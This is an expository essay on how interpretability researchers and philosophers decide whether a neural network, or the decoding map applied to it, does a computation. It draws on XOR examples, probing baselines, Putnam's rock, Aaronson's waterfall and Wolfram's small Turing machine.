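# Whether the neural network or the decoding map does the computation

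## Decoding maps and what it means for a network to run an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through several layers of simple numerical units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to the sum. The units' outputs for a particular input are the network's activations. Engineers set the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs, so nobody decides what an activation in a middle layer stands for. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Many of their results are claims that a network runs a particular algorithm, for example that a language model works out the grammar of a sentence, or that a network predicting moves in a board game keeps an internal record of the board.

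An algorithm has its own states, such as the current column and the carried digit in column addition. A network's activations aren't labeled with these states, so anyone who claims that a network does column addition has to supply a rule, called the decoding map, that turns patterns of activations into columns and carries. Another rule, the encoding, turns the problem (two numbers to add) into the system's starting state (the network's input). It seems natural to say that the network implements the algorithm if its activations, read through the decoding map, go through the algorithm's steps.

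The problem is that nothing so far limits the decoding map, so even a network that always settles into the same state can be said to encode any set of logical sentences. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) shows this by defining, for any such set, a map that sends that one state to exactly the situations in which all the sentences are true. (The paper calls this an encoding map, but it runs from network states to meanings, so it is a decoding map.) The paper compares this with John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an old word processor, if one may match states of the wall to states of the program at will. Hilary Putnam argued similarly about ordinary physical objects, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by asking how much computation the matching takes.

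The objection is that a powerful enough decoding map can do the computation itself, in which case a correct answer is no evidence that the network computed it. Interpretability researchers seldom use maps as arbitrary as Searle's. Their risk is a decoder that does use the activations, but only to recover the original problem, which it then solves itself.

### Two networks and one XOR

In an example small enough to check by hand, the input is two bits and the task is to tell whether they differ. This function is called XOR, for "exclusive or". Network A has a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of two units, which copy the two bits. The corresponding layer in network B has three units, two that copy the bits and one that holds their XOR. B gets the XOR by subtracting the output of an AND unit from that of an OR unit, both in an earlier layer. The OR unit switches on if at least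 one bit is 1, and the AND unit switches on only if both are.

| Input bits | XOR | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Best threshold guess from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) |

Suppose the decoder is a lookup table with a row for each activation pattern. It gets all four cases right on both A and B. A small neural network would work as well as the table, since one hidden layer is enough to represent an approximation of any function (Yang, 2025, *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*).

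A linear threshold decoder is much weaker. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a cut-off. On B it gets all four inputs right with a weight of 1 on the XOR unit, zeros elsewhere and a cut-off of ½. On A it gets at most three right. With weights w₁ and w₂ and cut-off t, it is right on (0, 0) only if t ≥ 0, and right on (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if w₁ > t and w₂ > t. Together these conditions imply w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, but being right on (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

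With A and the lookup table, the table computes the XOR, since it would give the same outputs if it received the two input bits directly. With B and the threshold decoder, the network computes the XOR in its OR and AND units, and the decoder only reads out the result. With B and the lookup table, the table might use the XOR unit, or it might ignore that unit and recompute the XOR from the two copies of the input bits. Both give the same outputs on all four inputs, so a perfect score from a flexible decoder doesn't show where the computation happens, even when the network does compute the XOR.

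### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that a network "has" XOR might mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, so that some decoder, however elaborate, could recover the XOR from the activations. This is true of A, but it is easy to satisfy. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, point out that if each layer depends only on the layer before it, anything that can be decoded from a later layer can also be decoded from an earlier one, because processing cannot add to the information already in the raw input. Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the mistake of treating the presence of information as evidence that a system computes with it. The retina contains the information needed to recognise a face but does not recognise faces.

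A stronger claim is that a limited reader can extract the information. With a threshold decoder as the reader, B passes and A fails. Researchers disagree about how to limit the reader. Many neuroscientists have allowed only linear readers, on the ground that this is roughly what the next brain region can do, but Ivanova and colleagues object that most layer-to-layer steps in language networks are nonlinear. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes instead that the reader should have the same architecture as the component of the network whose abilities are in question. By that rule A would pass if its next layers contained OR and AND units, and rightly, since those layers could go on to compute XOR, though they haven't yet done so. This kind of readability shows what the network could do next with its activations. Similarly, *Representation in large language models* (2025),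 a philosophical analysis, counts information as represented only if the system itself can exploit it.

The claim that the network uses the information needs separate evidence. Suppose B's output layer reads only the first copied bit. A threshold decoder can still read the XOR unit perfectly, but the unit has no effect on the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found something similar in a language model that infers the expertise of the person it is talking to. The attribute was easiest to decode at layer 8, where changing it had no effect, and changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not hold elsewhere, but one such case is enough to show that readable information is not necessarily used.

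To test whether a network uses a property that can be decoded from its activations, researchers overwrite some activations in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. Some interventions erase the property. If a direction w in the space of activations carries it, one replaces the activation vector h by h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which removes the part of h that lies along w. Others swap in a value from a run on another input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that if the output stays the same after erasure, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. A changed output is better evidence, though it proves less than people often assume. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Predicting refusal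 from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the layer changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that one has found *the* refusal mechanism.

There are also intermediate grades. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes a decoder that works on data like its training data from one that still works when the experimenter changes the parts of the input that the property depends on. It then turns to steering the model by editing the signal.

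The strongest claim is that the network runs the algorithm. Suppose B gets a third input bit and reports whether the number of ones among the three is odd. One algorithm for this takes the XOR of bits one and two, then combines it with bit three. Another starts with bits two and three, then brings in bit one. Their outputs agree on all eight inputs, so we can't tell from B's behaviour which one it runs, but we can tell with a swap. We run B on (0, 0, 0) but overwrite the XOR unit with the value it has on (1, 0, 0). If B follows the first algorithm, its output must flip from 0 to 1, and it must match that algorithm's predictions for every other swap. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on this idea, in which an algorithm is a faithful account of a network when interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. Someone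 must still specify which activations correspond to which variable of the algorithm, and the theory allows an invertible re-expression of the activations first (an alignment map), so the question about the power of the map applies here too.

### What the decoder costs

Success with an unlimited decoder is weak evidence that the network does the computation, so the obvious remedy is to measure how much computation the decoder does and compare it with the amount needed to solve the problem from the raw input. If the activations don't reduce the computation needed, the network has contributed nothing to the answer. On XOR, A's activations don't reduce the decoder's work, while B's let it read the answer from one unit instead of computing a nonlinear function.

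A decoder's complexity can be measured by its running time or memory, the length of its description, or the number of labelled examples needed to learn it. These three measures can give very different results. Suppose a network has copied 20 bits into its hidden layer and the decoder must determine whether the number of ones is odd. One decoder reads the bits in order and flips a stored bit at each 1. It takes 20 steps, needs one bit of memory besides its current position, and fits in a line of code. Another decoder is a lookup table, which takes one step but has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rows. A learner that assumes nothing about the pattern needs a labelled example for each row. The first decoder needs no examples if its author already knows the algorithm, but then the author has supplied the algorithm.

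A low score on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network does the computation. A program that factors a huge number by trying every possible divisor is a few lines long but would run for longer than anyone could wait. If only length counts, a decoder that ignores the network and factors the number this way looks very simple. Aaronson's reply to Putnam counts running time. Work on neural networks has mostly counted description length and the number of training examples, partly because a trained decoder with a fixed architecture always runs quickly. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes one measure of each kind. Both measure how much is needed to reach a fixed target error, whereas older measures fixed the size of the dataset and measured how well the decoder performed.

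### The untrained network

A simpler check is to run the same decoding procedure on a network of the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this untrained-network baseline by describing a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a well-known language network, with its weights randomised. A simple probe (a small model that learns to predict a property from activations) was given the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, and it still distinguished positive from negative sentences at better than chance.

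The XOR example shows how this can happen even with a linear decoder. A fails because its four activation patterns are the corners of a flat square. If the two bits instead pass through a wide enough layer of nonlinear units with random weights, the four patterns will almost always no longer lie in a single plane. A linear threshold can then classify all four correctly, for XOR or any other labelling. The random layer was not trained on XOR. Its nonlinearity makes the patterns linearly separable, and the decoder's weights, which are chosen using the labels, determine which function is computed.

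Probes can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. For *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), researchers probed a network that generates candidate drug molecules, and an untrained copy of it, on 32,054 molecules. The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without, and on every property the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network. Only the trained network produces good molecules, so training changed something that these probes don't detect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a larger gap from a search for readable single dimensions in three language models. On Qwen 3.5-4B the average score was 0.801 with training and 0.608 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. In two of the three models, none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75 with random weights.

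The comparison isolates what training added by subtracting what the architecture and input supply without it. It doesn't separate the network's contribution to what remains from the decoder's. *The Dead Salmons* itself calls passing such a test a low bar.

### The assumption behind linear decoders

Much interpretability work uses only linear decoders, and researchers usually justify this by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode properties as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the activation vector for an input x is roughly a sum, h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where each φᵢ is a fixed direction for one property and αᵢ is how strongly that property holds for x. One reads a property by projecting h(x) onto its direction and changes it by adding more of that direction. XOR has a direction in network B, the axis of the third unit, but has none in network A.

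If the linear representation hypothesis held for everything, a linear decoder would be close to ideal, because it could find what the network encodes but would be too weak to compute much on its own. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which a network represents all the properties it uses as directions, from a weak one, in which it represents some of them that way. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models place the days of the week on a circle, so no single direction means "later in the week". The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute. Most papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it to justify a linear tool, and the best-known theoretical arguments for it apply only to a network's last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)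 treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

Some variables are also easier to decode linearly than others. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network, built around ANDs of its inputs, from which a linear decoder can read both an input bit and the XOR of two bits. The decoder needs a largest weight of 4 for the bit and 40/3 for the XOR. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so a decoder that could learn either will tend to learn the bit.

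Barez and colleagues give two explanations for why a nonlinear decoder succeeds on a property when a linear one fails. The network may encode the property in a curved or tangled form, or the decoder may be computing it from other information in the activations, as the lookup table did with network A. Both explanations fit the same two accuracy scores, so comparing the scores doesn't show which is correct.

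## The waterfall that plays chess: Putnam's argument and Aaronson's reply

Philosophers encountered over-powerful decoding maps well before interpretability researchers did, in an argument about minds. Computational functionalism is the view that a system has a mind because it runs the right computation, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object runs every computation of a certain basic kind. If the proof works, a rock runs whatever computation functionalists think gives people their minds, so functionalism implies that rocks have minds too. Putnam took this as a reason to reject functionalism.

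### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The computations in Putnam's proof are finite-state automata, each of which consists of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. His example alternates between two states, A and B. He considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divides the time into seven minutes. The rock's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. So the sets of states it passes through in the seven minutes, s₁ to s₇, don't overlap. Putnam then defines a physical state a, which covers s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇, and a physical state b, which covers s₂, s₄ and s₆. If a is mapped to A and b to B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

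For a different automaton, one works out the states it would go through and groups the minutes to match. The decoding map is a table with seven rows, which somebody has to fill in by running the automaton on paper. The rock's only contribution is that it changes from minute to minute.

Searle's argument about the wall and the WordStar program is looser than Putnam's. A wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, and Searle holds that some pattern in this motion must have the same structure as the running program. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that one can reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern exists. Putnam's proof is harder to dismiss because it constructs the pattern.

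### Cases that never came up

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam's map covers only what happened to the rock on one occasion. A rule such as "B follows A" has to hold on every occasion when the system might be in A. One extra photon would have sent the rock through different physical states, and Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee that these would still map to A and then B. Many automata also have states that a particular run never reaches. If the rule adds that D follows C and E follows D, the rock needs physical states for C, D and E, and it has to be disposed to pass from one to the next, but Putnam's map doesn't include any such states.

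Researchers test the same kind of condition when they overwrite an activation in a neural network to see whether the output changes as an algorithm predicts. The condition is easier to test in a network than in a rock, because researchers can rerun the network on any input.

Sprevak reports that philosophers generally assumed for a while that this requirement defeated Putnam's argument. Chalmers himself then showed how little it excludes. Suppose the object contains a clock, meaning any part that steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position it is in. The mapping pairs [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on, where [3, 1] means "clock at 3, dial at 1", with the states that the automaton goes through from its usual start. If some state of the automaton hasn't come up, the mapping pairs it with [1, 2] and follows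 the automaton from there along [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on, using a new dial position for each fresh start until every state is paired. The transitions now also hold in the cases that didn't occur, because the clock would have kept advancing from any dial position. An object as simple as a rock with a wristwatch taped to it therefore implements every automaton of Putnam's kind.

Chalmers replies that these automata are too simple to matter. They take no input, so their states form a chain that ends in a loop, or at best a few such chains. An automaton with inputs can branch, because its next state depends on the input as well as its current state. But the same trick works on automata with inputs. For example, one machine might answer 0 to everything, while another takes a number, checks whether it is prime, and answers 0 either way. They behave identically, though only the second does any arithmetic.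 If we give the first machine a dial and a recorder that stores all its inputs, we can pair each possible record with the state the prime checker would have reached after the same inputs. Every transition is then correct, including those for inputs that nobody has entered, so by this definition the first machine implements the prime checker. Chalmers finds the result counterintuitive but concedes that he has to accept it for automata of this kind.

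Like network A in the XOR example, the recorder stores a copy of the input, and the map does the arithmetic. The requirement about cases that were not run limits which systems qualify but not what the map may compute, so a map can satisfy it by computing more.

Chalmers's own solution is to use a different kind of automaton, which he calls a combinatorial state automaton. Its states are lists of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The transitions must also come out right when one recombines the components in new ways. A trivial implementation would then need every region to keep a record of every other region. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start. No physical system can grow like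 that. Chalmers is still unhappy that such a system would count as an implementation if it existed. He suggests an extra condition, perhaps that one uniform mechanism should underlie each transition, but leaves the details to others.

Sprevak argues that the move fails anyway. Each region of a rock is itself an open physical system, so Putnam's argument applies to it, and one can treat the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs. Together, the regions then go through any sequence of component lists one likes. Sprevak adds that it isn't hard to extend this to cases that were not run, but he doesn't give the construction, and Chalmers's count of the growing records is an objection to that step. I don't think this argument settles the matter.

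Sprevak's other point is harder to answer. Chalmers's condition depends on what makes components "independent", and separate regions of space can't be the right criterion. Several radio signals can share the same space at different frequencies, and a computer may move data around its memory while a program runs. Similarly, if a neural network encodes a property as a direction in activation space, the property is spread over many units that also encode other properties. Taken literally, Chalmers's condition would disqualify most of the variables that interpretability researchers look for.

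### A waterfall with labels

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* restates the argument in a form that makes it easy to measure how much of the computation the decoding map does. His example is a natural waterfall such as Niagara Falls, which takes each possible starting state to some final state. If the laws of physics are reversible, different starting states lead to different final states. Suppose the starting states s₁, …, sₙ lead to the final states t₁, …, tₙ. For any permutation (rearrangement) σ of the numbers 1 to n, we can label each sᵢ with i and each tᵢ with σ(i). Under these labels, the waterfall takes i to σ(i), so it "computes" σ.

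The permutation can represent nearly anything. Many chess positions share a best move, so the mapping from positions to best moves isn't one-to-one, but it becomes one-to-one if the output includes the position along with the move.

An example with four states is enough to show how it works. Suppose the task is to double a number from 1 to 4 and keep the remainder after division by 5. This takes 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3. Tripling the number and keeping the remainder also permutes these four numbers.

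| Starting state | Its label | Final state | Final label for doubling | Final label for tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | t₁ | 2 | 3 |
| s₂ | 2 | t₂ | 4 | 1 |
| s₃ | 3 | t₃ | 1 | 4 |
| s₄ | 4 | t₄ | 3 | 2 |

The water does the same thing in both cases. There are 24 ways to put four labels on four final states, so these four trajectories "compute" 24 different functions. Whoever wrote a 1 beside t₃ in the doubling column first had to work out that twice 3 is 6, which is 1 modulo 5.

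With larger inputs the list of labels becomes enormous. A 20-bit input can take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 values, and each final state needs a 20-bit label, so the list holds about 21 million bits. If one names each final state after the starting state it came from, the list gives σ(1) for input 1, σ(2) for input 2, and so on, which makes it the answer table. Compression doesn't help much in general, because there are so many permutations of a million items that specifying an arbitrary one takes at least 19.4 million bits. Some permutations, such as doubling, follow a short rule that can replace the list. But then the person reading the waterfall has to apply the rule to get every answer, and the rule is the algorithm that the waterfall was meant to be running.

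### Deleting the waterfall

Aaronson asks how anyone would use a waterfall to choose a chess move. They would need a reduction, a procedure that solves one problem by translating it into another and translating the answer back. An encoding would turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and a decoding map would turn the final state into a good move. Both translations have to be efficient, or there is no point in using the waterfall. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem itself and make no essential use of the water.

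He turns this into a conjecture about any chess program that can submit a starting state to the waterfall and get back the final state without computing it. (Computer scientists call such a subroutine an oracle.) He conjectures that some other program plays equally well, with similar amounts of time and memory, without using the waterfall. If this is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess. Like the comparison with an untrained network, this test checks whether performance survives when something is removed, but Aaronson removes the whole system rather than only its training.

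Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, had already encountered maps that do all the computation. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as Sudoku puzzles of any size. An NP problem is NP-complete if an oracle that instantly answers any instance of it would let a polynomial-time program solve every other problem in NP. The condition is demanding because nearly all theorists believe that polynomial time isn't enough to solve the hardest NP problems without help.

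Suppose we define the hardest problems in P the same way, as those whose oracle lets a polynomial-time program solve everything else in P. Then every problem in P qualifies. For example, multiplication "reduces" to checking whether a list is in alphabetical order, because the program can multiply the numbers itself without using the oracle. Since the program can solve the problem on its own, the reduction doesn't show that the oracle's problem is hard.

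Theorists fix this by weakening the translator. In a popular definition of P-completeness, the translating program can reread its input but has only about log n bits of working memory for an input of n bits. For a million-bit input, that is roughly 20 bits, enough to keep track of a place in the input but far too little to store it. Theorists strongly believe, though nobody has proved, that such a program can't solve every problem in P by itself. If it can do so with an oracle's help, the oracle is probably doing some of the computation.

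Aaronson draws a general rule from this. A claim that two computations are equivalent, such as playing chess and simulating a waterfall, has content only if one can translate between them within a model of computation too weak to solve either problem. Unlike the lookup table, the threshold decoder on network B meets this condition, since no threshold decoder can compute XOR from the two input bits.

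How weak the translator must be depends on the problem. Telling whether the number of ones is odd, as with the 20 copied bits, takes only one stored bit, so a translator with log n bits of memory can do the whole computation itself. That makes it useless for parity, though it is a sensible choice for hard problems in P. So no single family of decoders is safe for every claim about every network.

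Passing the test also doesn't mean that the system runs the algorithm in question. The wide random layer in the XOR example passes because a threshold decoder can't compute XOR without it, but the layer would work equally well for any other function of two bits. A real bucket of water has likewise helped a simple reader solve problems it couldn't solve alone.

### Is the conjecture any good?

Nobody has proved the waterfall conjecture, and a proof seems out of reach because it would need a precise account of the physics of waterfalls and of how their states become strings of bits. Aaronson admits that he has neither. Even the much cleaner claim that P and NP differ remains unproved. He replies that a conjecture still forces its opponents to take a position. Someone who doubts that quantum computers will ever be faster in practice must give a reason, such as that quantum mechanics is wrong,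 that fast ordinary algorithms exist but haven't been found, or that the overheads cancel the gain. Anyone who rejects the waterfall conjecture is likewise committed to the existence of a chess program that a waterfall speeds up, and can settle the argument by producing it. I find this convincing for the waterfall, because nobody has a candidate for such a program.

A more serious worry for neural networks is that complexity theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, while a network has a fixed size. Aaronson raises this problem himself, again using chess. Perfect play on an n × n board provably takes time exponential in n. On the ordinary 8 × 8 board it takes some fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and an analysis based only on growth must treat any fixed number as negligible. Aaronson answers that asymptotic results could in principle mislead in this way but rarely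 do, so we can rely on them until someone shows otherwise.

For a single network, counting bits gives a better answer, and it doesn't require a limit at infinity. A decoder with a thousand 32-bit weights holds 32,000 bits, so it can't contain an arbitrary answer table for 20-bit inputs, which needs about 600 times as many. If the decoder still reads the right answers from the network's activations for a permutation with no short rule, most of the table must be in the network. The argument is weaker when the task follows a short rule, as most interesting tasks do, because a small decoder might have learned the rule.

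Aaronson also has to say which encodings are allowed, because his conjecture assumes a "reasonable" way of writing the waterfall's states as strings of bits. A sceptic may suspect that "reasonable" just means "doesn't contain the answers". Aaronson anticipates this objection and replies that every computational problem comes with a commitment about how its inputs and outputs are written. Factoring would be trivial if whole numbers were written as lists of their prime factors, but nobody would conclude that factoring is easy. Similarly, if describing the waterfall's states in the chosen way already required solving chess problems, the task would no longer be merely to simulate a waterfall.

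That reply is right, but it leaves the choice of a starting description to common sense. A physicist would presumably record the positions and velocities of the water to some precision. Under the rule about weak translators, any other encoding is then acceptable if a weak program can convert it to and from the physicist's. The chess labels fail because converting them takes a table or a chess program. An artificial network already has a starting description, because its activations are lists of numbers in a computer's memory.

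### One run or many

In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, the philosopher Paul Schweizer criticises the appeal to unrun cases, on which both Chalmers and Aaronson rely. No physical device gets all of these cases right. A simple Turing machine for addition needs only six instructions and handles numbers of any size, but any physical version breaks down when the numbers are too long. A six-digit pocket calculator can't add a million to a million. If a device must support unrun cases to count as an implementation, Schweizer thinks the number it must support depends on the purposes of whoever is asking. He distinguishes performing a computation, which a single run can do, from realising a whole formalism, which physical devices can only approximate. In one example, a person executes a program by hand but tosses a coin before each step and obeys the instruction only on heads. If the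 coin comes up heads every time, the person has carried out the computation, even though nothing guaranteed it.

Chalmers mentions a related puzzle about consciousness, which he credits to the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection that a system isn't currently using. What the system is doing stays exactly the same, but it would now behave differently in some other situation. It seems odd that this could switch off the system's experience.

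The puzzle matters less for claims about neural networks. The claim that a network does column addition is about its behaviour on many inputs, and a single correct sum would hardly support it. Schweizer is right that there's no sharp line, but the calculator and the waterfall still differ greatly. The calculator can add about half of the trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits without overflowing its display, and a person who can read ten digit shapes can read all of those answers. The map for a labelled waterfall needs a separate entry for each pair. Schweizer points out that Mark Bishop has extended Putnam's construction to cover any finite set of unrun cases specified beforehand. But the map-maker has to know the right sequence of states for every case before making the map, so the map supplies more of the computation with each extra case.

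Schweizer comes close to accepting this. He says that maps of Putnam's kind are drawn up after the fact and so can't tell anyone anything new, whereas people build computers to get answers they don't have. But he treats this as a difference in usefulness to us, and denies that it separates true implementations from false ones. Aaronson, by contrast, thinks his conjecture would give an observer-independent sense in which the waterfall has nothing to do with chess. Aaronson has the stronger case here, because once somebody has chosen the encodings and the model of computation, how much time a waterfall saves a chess program doesn't depend on what anyone finds useful.

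### Simple maps and natural maps

Aaronson counts the time and memory the map uses. Some philosophers have asked instead whether the map is natural or simple. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009), built a version of the triviality argument that, as Sprevak notes, requires even less of the physical system than Chalmers's version with a dial and recorder. He concluded that functionalists can resist such arguments, but only by giving up some of the independence from physical detail they usually claim for their descriptions. They might require, for example, that the physical states grouped under one label resemble one another.

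Chalmers considered the objection that Putnam's grouped states are unnatural, but set it aside because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Accepted physical properties also group very different states together. Sprevak's examples are a rock's net thermal energy and electric charge, each compatible with a huge number of particle arrangements, and the states of an ordinary PC, which consist of signals in scattered components.

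In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Tyler Millhouse replaces naturalness with something one can in principle measure. He treats a computational interpretation as a pair of maps, one from physical states to the states of an abstract machine and one from the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. The maps must also hold for inputs that were never run. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, he prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

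The waterfall's answer table does badly by this standard, but a short map can also do all of the computation, like the short program that factors by trying every divisor. Because the waterfall is reversible, its final state determines its starting state, and therefore the chess position. A decoder could run the physics backwards, recover the position, and then search every possible continuation of the game. Its description is short, since it needs only the laws governing water, an encoding of the board and the rules of chess, but it would run for longer than the age of the universe. A criterion based on length ranks this decoder above the table, although the decoder does all of the chess computation. Aaronson's conjecture handles the case correctly, because removing the waterfall would, if anything, speed the decoder up.

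Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant. The constant stops mattering as data grow without limit, but for one physical system it might be larger than the difference in complexity between two rival maps. A language with the waterfall's chess labels built in would make the chess interpretation look simple. So Millhouse needs a reasonable language, just as Aaronson needs reasonable encodings.

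Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses description length for a different purpose, to separate memorising from knowing. The preprint defines a system's intelligence density as log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description. A table with 2²⁰ entries of 20 bits scores 20 / 20,971,520, or about one in a million, and the score falls as the table gets bigger. A multiplication algorithm stays the same length however long the numbers get, so its score rises without limit. A circuit that adds n-bit numbers is an intermediate case because it has to grow with n, so Choi says it computes addition without knowing it. By that standard, a network with a fixed number of inputs also computes without knowing, unless one can apply it repeatedly to longer and longer problems.

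Choi gives a rock a score of roughly zero because its responses to different treatment are easy to predict from one another. Putnam could object that this counts the rock's raw responses, and that under his map they would be as varied as anyone liked. The natural answer is to include the map in the description whenever one counts the mapped outputs. The system is then a lookup table plus a rock, and its score is still close to zero.

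### Answers from 2025 and 2026

The argument is getting attention again because people now ask whether AI systems could be conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to that possibility, one of which covers triviality and cases that are never run. They describe the dispute as open, with Putnam and Searle on one side and Chalmers and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini on the other, and say that philosophers and computer scientists still need to work out what makes two physical processes run the same algorithm.

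Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply to Putnam more directly. They concede that labels depend on an observer, since one voltage trace can stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock prices and nothing in the voltage favours either reading. But they deny that causal organisation depends on an observer. Engineers call a high voltage "1" by convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate and switches the next transistor is a fact about the circuit. On their account, a computational property belongs to the system itself only if it survives relabelling of the system's variables, as a triangle stays a triangle when the axes rotate, and shows up in how the system responds to interventions.

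The waterfall fails the relabelling condition, because changing the final labels turns its computation from doubling to tripling without changing how the water moves. Ma and Kanai's requirement about interventions extends Chalmers's point about cases that weren't run. They write that an isolated trajectory settles very little, while an organised space of possible trajectories settles much more. They offer the two conditions as necessary for a computation to matter to consciousness, but don't claim that a system that meets them is conscious.

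Their account constrains the choice of variables less. Intervening on a system requires first dividing it into parts, and Ma and Kanai grant that this takes theory. They expect experiments to expose a bad division, since it would predict dependencies that fail to appear. That is plausible when the candidate divisions are few and simple. It is less plausible for a neural network if a researcher may first re-express its activations through any invertible map. The map can then build variables that respond to interventions in whatever way the algorithm requires, as a 2025 theorem about networks confirmed.

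## A disputed Turing machine, encrypted computation and a bucket of water

Under Aaronson's rule, the translation between two computations must be too weak to solve either problem. This easily rules out the labelled waterfall, where the translation does all the computing. A 2007 dispute about a very small Turing machine is a harder test, because the translation was weak and people still disagreed about what did the computing.

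### Six instructions and an endless tape

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that works on a tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step it looks up its current state and the symbol under its head in a fixed table. The table dictates which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can run any program that someone writes on its tape. Mathematicians have looked for the smallest one since the 1950s. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, suspected that two states and three symbols were enough, and in 2007 he offered $25,000 for a proof or a refutation. This is his whole machine:

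| Symbol read | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 1, move right, go to B | write 2, move left, go to A |
| 1 | write 2, move left, stay in A | write 2, move right, stay in B |
| 2 | write 1, move left, stay in A | write 0, move right, go to A |

If the machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, after five steps the tape reads 1, 0, 2 with zeros on either side. No instruction makes the machine stop, so anyone who wants an answer from it also needs a rule for when and where to read the tape.

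On 24 October the Wolfram Science Group announced that Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate in Birmingham, had won with a 40-page proof that the machine is universal (*Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Prize*, 2007). Smith showed that it can imitate any cyclic tag system, a simple kind of program that mathematicians already knew could do any computation. A cyclic tag system has a row of bits and a list of words that it cycles through, one per step. At each step it deletes the first bit and, if that bit was a 1, adds the current word to the end of the row. With the words 10 and 1, the row 11 becomes 110, then 101, then 0110, then 110.

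*Smallest universal machine*, Urquhart's post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes Smith's summary of his proof. Smith first shows that the machine can imitate any such system for a finite number of steps, provided that the starting tape encodes that number. He then uses this result to show that the machine can do so indefinitely. Urquhart complained that the notion of "universal" here seemed unclear.

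The difficulty is that Smith's second stage needs a tape carrying an infinite pattern that never repeats. A universal machine normally starts with a finite program and finite data on an otherwise blank tape. An infinite pattern can contain information that no computer could work out. For example, Turing proved that no machine can compute a complete list of which programs eventually stop. If that list were already on the tape, a trivial machine could find out whether a program stops by moving to the right square and reading it. So a proof about a machine that starts with an infinite pattern means little without an account of what kind of process could have written the pattern.

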